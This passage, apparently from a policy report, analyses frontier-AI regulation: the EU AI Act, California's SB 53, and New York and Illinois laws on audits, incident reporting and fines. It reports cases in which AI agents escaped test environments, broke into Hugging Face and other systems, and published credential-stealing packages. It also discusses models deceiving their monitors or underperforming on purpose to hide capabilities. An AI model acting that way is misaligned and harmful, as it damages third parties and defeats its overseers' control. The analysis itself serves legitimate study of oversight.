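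Voters are less hostile to AI regulation than the president is. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, which limits how much pressure the election result puts on Republicans.

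Democrats also disagree among themselves over licensing, liability and bank-style federal charters for AI companies, according to National Law Review. They generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act, whose bipartisan support gives it a better chance in the Senate, would instead stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Wiener, who won a House seat in November, favours federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

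Wiblin suggests attaching measures to bills that are hard for a president to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and starting with subjects both parties agree on, such as the theft of model weights by China. He proposes that Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. This condition on training would be much like the security requirement in a licence. The race argument supports it, because a developer gains little from staying ahead if its rival can steal each new model.

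## Conditions for selling in a market: the EU rules for general-purpose models

While Congress debated its bills, the European Union began enforcing a law on frontier models. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets conditions that a developer must meet to sell a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It does not require a licence to train or release a model.

### Duties for every model and for the largest

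The Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are products built on models, such as chatbots or tools that rank job applicants. Most of the Act concerns systems. Legislators added the rules on models late in the negotiations, after the release of ChatGPT.

The EU rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A foreign developer must also appoint a representative in the EU, as the Russian article *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026) notes.

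Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would reach in about three days. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold as training methods improve, whereas the US FRONTIER Act would only let the regulator raise its threshold.

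The developer of such a model has four additional duties:

- It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce the systemic risks.
- It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

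The risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Open-weight models are exempt from some documentation duties, but the Arabic news site Arab48 notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

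The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides more. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

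OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral all signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the major Chinese developers was among the first signatories.

Meta's rivals signed the Code even though Meta refused. Under the race argument, they would have refused too if signing had put them at a large competitive disadvantage. But this is weak evidence that companies will accept restraint that disadvantages them, because the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signing also has a benefit, as the Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and that they can expect "increased trust".

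### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

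For a developer that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, the largest possible fine would equal 15% of one year's European sales. Some companies might accept that, but losing access to the market would be worse. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

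*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission conducts an evaluation. The Commission specifies what access it needs and by when. It can ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch what the evaluators do. Outside experts may carry out the work, and the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months.

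Before fining a developer, the Commission must show it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A developer might contest that, because the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

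The AI Office may also lack the staff to use these powers fully. Shortly before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff members worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In an open letter, several campaign groups and researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and test results.

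### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its powers for the first time in late August. It sent questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring to developers of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

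Mondaq describes the AI Office's requests for information as legally binding. However, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", a term that Mondaq, writing about AI systems, uses for requests that a company may decline to answer. The distinction had no practical effect on the safety questions, because every company replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

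The AI Office then turned to the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays but has not verified. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe and what the companies had changed since.

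Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A duty to report incidents can't help with those the developer has missed. In late November the Commission was still gathering information.

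### Incidents that the definition misses

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, finds that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, could plausibly meet the definition only as harm to property. But "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. Read literally, the Act may not have required OpenAI to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

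The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both interpret the duty more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model. LawAI thinks this is the better interpretation because the reports exist to warn the regulator of systemic risks, but neither document binds a court.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suggests uncertainty about the law may partly explain this.

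Another difficulty is that the Act covers models on the EU market, and the model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it publicly during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that a proper report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the incident.

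Constantin reports that some lawyers go further and think the exclusion for research and development exempts all such testing from the Act. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory. The phrase therefore fits an accidental escape poorly, even though the agents attacked real companies.

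LawAI recommends that the Commission clarify the definition of an incident and decide whether it covers near misses. It also suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. These changes would make reporting more attractive to companies that worry about giving rivals or critics an advantage.

### Why a condition of sale is different

Unlike a licence to train, which puts a country's own developers at a disadvantage against foreign ones, a condition of sale applies to both. The AI Act binds all developers that sell general-purpose models in the European market, so premise 5 of the race argument, that nobody can bind all the rivals that matter, is largely false there. OpenAI does not lose European customers to Google by complying, because Google has to comply as well.

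Competition can even strengthen the incentive to comply. Suppose two developers each earn 10 in Europe if both sell there, and one selling there alone earns 20. Compliance costs 4. If both comply, each keeps 6. If one leaves, it earns nothing there and the other keeps 16. Each developer therefore does better to comply and stay, whatever the other does.

This changes if compliance also slows a developer down elsewhere. Suppose that preparing for the European rules delays a worldwide launch and costs 8 in other markets, raising the total cost to 12. If both developers stay in Europe, each loses 2, but if only one stays, it gains 8. In equilibrium, one leaves and the other serves Europe alone. A developer can avoid the worldwide delay, though, by launching elsewhere first and in Europe later, so with compliance costs of this size, late releases are more likely than permanent withdrawal.

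The example assumes that the Commission can make every seller comply. That is doubtful for a foreign developer that publishes open weights and has no European revenue, since it has little to lose and anyone can copy the model.

### Products that Europe did not get

Critics of the EU's rules can point to Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots, which all launched in the United States in 2026 but were largely absent from the EU in October, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI Act caused these delays.

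The Siri case is the best documented. iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá* attributes the new Siri's delay in Europe to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large technology companies open their platforms to rivals. Apple says regulators want it to give other companies' AI systems almost unlimited access to users' devices, which it considers unsafe. The Commission replies that the decision was Apple's alone. Apple planned to offer the new Siri in the EU on Macs but not on iPhones, iPads or watches. The AI Act does not distinguish between these devices, so it is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

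Some analysts still see a connection with AI rules. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* mentions the AI Act's emphasis on transparency, but says nobody had disclosed the exact reasons. It reports that Siri was also unavailable in China, where Apple was dealing with regulators as well.

Data protection law is another likely cause of delays. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) reports research that attributes slower releases of language models to this law. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because of an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over training on users' personal data. Repealing the AI Act's rules on models would leave data protection law and the Digital Markets Act in place.

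Europe has also lost access to models for reasons unrelated to its own laws, so looser EU rules would not have prevented the loss. In June 2026 Anthropic halted access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the halt a "wake-up call". *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) attributes Austria's proposal to worries about European dependence on American models after US restrictions.

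The claim that the Act drives away investment is harder to test. Europe attracted much less AI investment than the United States before the Act existed, so the gap alone doesn't show that the Act reduced investment. Testing the claim would require measuring how investment changed when the rules for models took effect, and separating the Act's effect from those of energy prices, access to capital and other EU laws. By December 2026 the Commission had been able to enforce the rules for only four months, too short a time for such a comparison to show much.

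### Whether the rules spread

Supporters of the Act predict nearly the opposite. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* suggests that the Act could set a global standard, as the EU's data protection law did for privacy. Political scientists and lawyers call this the Brussels effect. It can happen when foreign governments copy an EU law, or when companies apply EU standards everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more.

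The second route is plausible for some of the duties on models. A developer that tests a model for dangerous skills learns something that applies in every country. It also has to protect the model's weights everywhere, since a thief could steal any copy. But when the EU's rules concern a product's features, a company can easily limit their effect to the EU, as Apple did with Siri. It can also publish a summary of its training data without changing how it trains its models.

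Several large developers had published safety frameworks before the Act's duties took effect, so a company that follows similar practices worldwide is not necessarily doing so because of the Act. American laws that resemble the Act were not necessarily influenced by it either.

The EU has had less success in persuading governments. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU, having failed to win over President Trump, renewed its push for a global AI pact in November, after the US midterm elections. Even without a pact, the EU may have a modest influence. LawAI notes that the Act allows European regulators to share information from incident reports with their American counterparts. US officials could therefore learn of an incident that US law did not require a company to disclose.

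### What the Omnibus postponed

If stricter jurisdictions lose business to more lenient ones, their lawmakers should feel pressure to relax the rules. The EU did relax parts of the AI Act in July 2026, through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the main changes.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
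|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content | None | 2 December 2026 |

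Competitiveness was one reason for the delays. Another was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to follow. The Omnibus is therefore evidence of competitive pressure on the law, but it doesn't show how much of the delay that pressure caused.

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which affect a great many European companies, including ordinary employers and manufacturers. It kept the strictest rules for general-purpose models, which affect a small number of developers, most of them American. This fits the race argument between jurisdictions, since a government has less reason to fear a rule that mainly burdens foreign companies. The new ban also shows that lawmakers were willing to tighten the Act where they saw a clear harm. The maximum fine for breaking it is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU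 bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

When rules mainly bind foreign companies, those companies' government can retaliate. In July the EU fined Google almost $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, and Trump threatened substantial tariffs in response. A large fine on an American AI developer could provoke the same reaction, so the Commission might hesitate to impose one even though it has the legal power.

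### Models that never enter the market

Under the amended AI Act, the rules for general-purpose models apply to a developer only if it supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The rules for AI systems are broader. They apply to a foreign provider if people in the EU use the system's output, even if the provider never sold the system there. The Act has no equivalent clause for general-purpose models.

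An American or Chinese developer could therefore train a model and use it only inside the company without having any obligations to the Commission for that model. It could use the model to write code and run experiments for a successor, then sell only the successor in Europe. The Act would apply to the successor, but the Commission would have no clear right to examine the earlier model. LawAI suggests extending incident reporting to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, though it is unsure whether the current law allows this.

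Some lawyers argue that a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait until launch. Under this interpretation, the Act would influence how companies train models they plan to sell in Europe. It would still not apply to a model never meant for Europe, including one that a government built for its own strategic advantage. The EU's influence depends on developers wanting access to European customers, which a state seeking military power does not need.

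## Disclosure and audits: the laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that give officials much less power than the European Commission, which can inspect a model and keep it off the market. All three states' laws deal with safety plans, incident reports and other forms of transparency, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Illinois will also require independent audits. The laws don't make developers wait for permission to train or release a model, so developers lose little time by complying. Premise 1 of the race argument, that slowing down means falling behind, therefore has little force against these laws.

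### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

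A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan has to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the weights and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company can change the plan at any time but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

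In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and say how far outsiders were involved, by the time it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The EU's rules largely don't cover internal deployment. However, the company designs the assessment itself, and the summary it sends to the state is exempt from California's public records law.

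Smaller frontier developers must publish some basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents. But the fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model before earning much revenue could ignore its duties without risking that fine. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow definition of who is covered to late amendments. An engineer without these duties who noticed a danger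 would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### The incident that nobody had to report

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

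- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

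The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 tested this definition. The intrusion lasted several days and involved thousands of actions, according to a paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Yet Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody died or was hurt, and nobody has claimed damage close to $1 billion. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thinks that only the deception category might apply, and that even this is far from clear. The models escaped from a test environment, but it is debatable whether they did so by deceiving OpenAI.

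California's law expressly includes damage to intangible property, which the EU's definition seems to leave out, but this made no difference for the break-in because the law's damage threshold is $1 billion. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, says Governor Newsom made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and later signing the narrower SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 more favourably, as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers may act too late if they wait for complete evidence, but may fix bad rules in place if they act without it. Because companies know most about the risks, the law lets them design their own precautions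 and gives the government a way to check their claims.

By that standard, the first year produced little public evidence about incidents. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027, and the summary won't include incidents outside the definition unless someone reported them anyway. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen outside evaluation. Varona (2026) reports, in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, that on 18 November 2026 the state proposed going further, with safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies.

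### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The bill awaiting the governor's signature allowed fines of up to $30 million and had no whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

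Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* describes it as the first law to require outside safety auditors. One draft of California's earlier law, SB 53, also required annual audits and allowed time for an auditing industry to grow, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

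### Following a plan and having a good one

The audits in that draft of SB 53 would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety plan. They would not have judged the plan itself, so a developer could have passed by following an inadequate one.

Suppose a company promises to test each model's knowledge of dangerous biology and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60%. A model scores 55%, so the company releases it without safeguards. An auditor who repeats the test and also gets 55% can confirm that the company kept its promise. But if a model that scores 40% can already help someone make a pathogen, the company's threshold is too high. To find this out, the auditor would need knowledge of biology and an agreed view of how much risk is acceptable, and the company's records provide neither.

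SB 53 requires companies to keep the commitments they make in their safety plans, but it sets very few standards for how strong those commitments must be. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intent". The law can encourage weak plans, because a company can be fined for breaking a strict commitment but not for making a vague one.

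Even the simpler check can lead to disputes over wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own plan when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The plan required special safeguards against a model going rogue if it posed a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that the model met this condition but OpenAI had not put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the plan, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote the disputed text, and SB 53 provides no auditor to settle what it means.

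An auditor can judge whether a company's plan is adequate only against an agreed outside standard, which the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would lack too. It is therefore easier to start by auditing a company against its own plan. Over time, auditors who had seen several companies' plans could at least identify the weakest.

### How an audit would work

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe what a full audit of a frontier developer would involve. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they may have an interest in a market for audits. They want auditors to verify companies' claims and to evaluate companies' practices against regulations and industry best practice.

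Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. A developer may keep its public chatbot under tight control while its staff use a more capable model with wider permissions, so an accurate audit of the chatbot alone could still give a false picture of the company. Companies also change a model's tools and filters after a test, which can make the same model more dangerous.

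The auditor needs access to confidential information, such as training logs, records of how the company divides its compute, and minutes of safety decisions. The auditor can also interview staff to find out whether they follow the written procedures. To protect trade secrets, the company might show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

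With this access, the auditor can repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it reported the results honestly. The auditor also looks for signs that a model is deliberately performing badly to hide what it can do, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use.

How much an audit can establish depends on the time and access the auditor has. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

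| Level | Typical length | Access | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals, compute records, and interviews across the company | Possible by mid-2026 with investment |
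| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough to detect active deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

They recommend the first level (AAL-1) for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch deliberate fraud.

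At the end, the auditor reports what the audit covered, the level of assurance, the findings and the reasons for them. The company can correct factual errors but should not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. The public may get a summary or a redacted version. Because AI systems change often, a finding should lapse once the assumptions behind it no longer hold. An annual audit would therefore need additional checks after a major release or a serious incident.

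### Who pays the auditor

In financial auditing, the company under audit usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the frauds at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. This problem would be hard to avoid in frontier AI, because there are so few developers that a specialist auditor could lose a large part of its income if one client left.

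Brundage and colleagues call for other ways of paying auditors, along with standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. For example, a public body could hire an auditor for each frontier developer, using money from a levy on all of them. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditing after Enron.

*Trust but Verify* recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. The field is small enough for such moves to matter. Of the people who worked on the paper, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives SB 53 reports. But long waiting periods would shrink the pool of experts further.

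Two California measures from September 2026 concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them. SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have rewarded companies for submitting to scrutiny, but it would also have left victims without compensation if the certifier had been careless, and given companies a strong reason to look for a lenient one.

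### What a $1 million fine means

Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion, a figure that no auditor has confirmed. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a company with that revenue takes in about $124,000 a minute. It would earn the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation in

$1,000,000 ÷ $124,000 ≈ 8 minutes.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.95 billion for the same company, almost 2,000 times as much. Even a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in about 18 hours.

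If skipping a safety assessment raised this company's revenue by 1% for one day, the extra revenue would be about $1.8 million. Some of that would go on costs, but the fine alone would hardly discourage a violation, even if the Attorney General were certain to discover it.

A breach can also lead to a lawsuit under other laws. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He had subpoenaed the company in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His claims rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older and broader than SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is asking for $2,500 per violation.

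The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta calls the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If each incident were one violation, the total would be $200,000. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading message that reached the public as a separate violation, and a million violations would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

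Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from its risky practices and change how it works, including through better monitoring and secure test environments, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could slow OpenAI's work and cost it far more than an SB 53 fine. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If OpenAI loses, the order will not apply to its rivals, although they may tighten their own controls to avoid being sued.

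After a breach, a company could also lose government contracts and business customers, or find it harder to get insurance. SB 53 adds to these risks indirectly by making companies publish plans, which prosecutors, customers and investors can compare with what the companies did. This pressure works only if somebody finds out about the breach.

### Why these laws passed

State legislators have had more success with modest bills that reflect what AI companies already do than with demanding ones, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers the period up to June 2026. According to the text of SB 53, the major developers had already begun to publish safety plans voluntarily. Making such a practice compulsory adds little burden for those companies and stops them from quietly abandoning it.

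Industry also helped keep the laws modest. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after technology companies lobbied. According to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, TechNet, an industry group, opposed the bill while it was before the Assembly unless legislators amended it. Mintz says that the leading AI laboratories did not publicly oppose the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it.

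This support shows that premise 1 is false for a rule that is easy enough to comply with, but it is little evidence that the same companies would accept a burdensome one. A developer that already publishes a safety plan can only gain when the law makes its competitors publish one too.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, which is hard to reconcile with Mintz's account unless the opposition was private. OpenAI had publicly opposed a different bill, SB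 1047, in 2024.

Monitoring takes staff and compute, so a duty to monitor would be more expensive than a duty to publish a plan. But OpenAI had already promised to spend more on such safeguards when it made the request, and a common rule would put its rivals to the same expense. The request is consistent both with sincerely wanting everyone to be more careful and with wanting to burden competitors. For the race argument, OpenAI's motive matters less than the fact that it asked for a duty that would bind everyone.

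There is also little sign that SB 53 has driven the industry out of California. The Los Angeles Times cites an August estimate that the state attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a weak test of the race between jurisdictions, because the law costs companies little and also applies to developers based elsewhere.

### The federal attempt to override state law

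Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The Senate rejected this by 99 votes to 1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Some members of Congress then wanted to put preemption into the annual defence bill. In November, 36 attorneys general from both parties objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

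The Trump administration has also tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had already asked for comments on using its own powers against these laws. California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general opposed the idea (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to override the states.

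In 2026 the argument shifted from blocking state rules to replacing them. Soon after Illinois legislators passed their bill, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included rules for frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the states' duties with federal ones. It had not passed by mid-November, so all three state laws still stood.

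Supporters of preemption argue that a single national rule is cheaper to follow than many state ones. This argument is fairly weak while only three states have such laws and the laws are similar, but it will become stronger if they diverge. The effect of preemption on safety depends on what replaces the state laws. The FRONTIER Act has its own yearly audits for large developers, so they would still be regulated, whereas the 2025 ban would have removed state duties without replacing them. Under SB 53, California can already let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

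### Whether disclosure exposes cheating

Premise 4 of the race argument is that nobody can detect cheating in time to respond. Disclosure could weaken this premise, but SB 53 was not designed to let companies check on one another. Suppose two developers agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP before 2028, and one of them secretly starts a larger run. SB 53 does not require that developer to announce the run. The developer's summaries to the state cover risks from models already in internal use, and the state keeps those summaries confidential. The other developer might not learn of the run until the model's release.

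An AAL-2 audit could do better, because the auditor would see how the company was using its compute, but annual audits could still come too late. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes about 290 days, so a company that started just after one audit could finish before the next. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fierce rivalry can reduce the longest delay that an agreement survives to about 11 months. To enforce such an agreement, auditors would need to monitor compute continuously and be free to tell the other party about a breach without revealing trade secrets.

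The two developers could make cheating riskier under existing law by writing the limit into their published safety plans as a precaution against catastrophic risk. Breaking the limit or lying about it would then violate SB 53, and the law would protect safety staff who reported the secret run to the Attorney General. Staff might report it within days, long before an auditor arrived. But the Attorney General would not have to tell the other developer, and either company could drop the limit from its plan and publish the change up to 30 days later.

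## Testing before release: the US and UK government evaluations

Audits examine how a company behaves, but its models' capabilities also need testing. The American and British governments each have a small organisation for this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. The UK government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Both test models before release if the developer agrees, but they cannot require a developer to provide a model or stop its release.

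### What the evaluators receive and test

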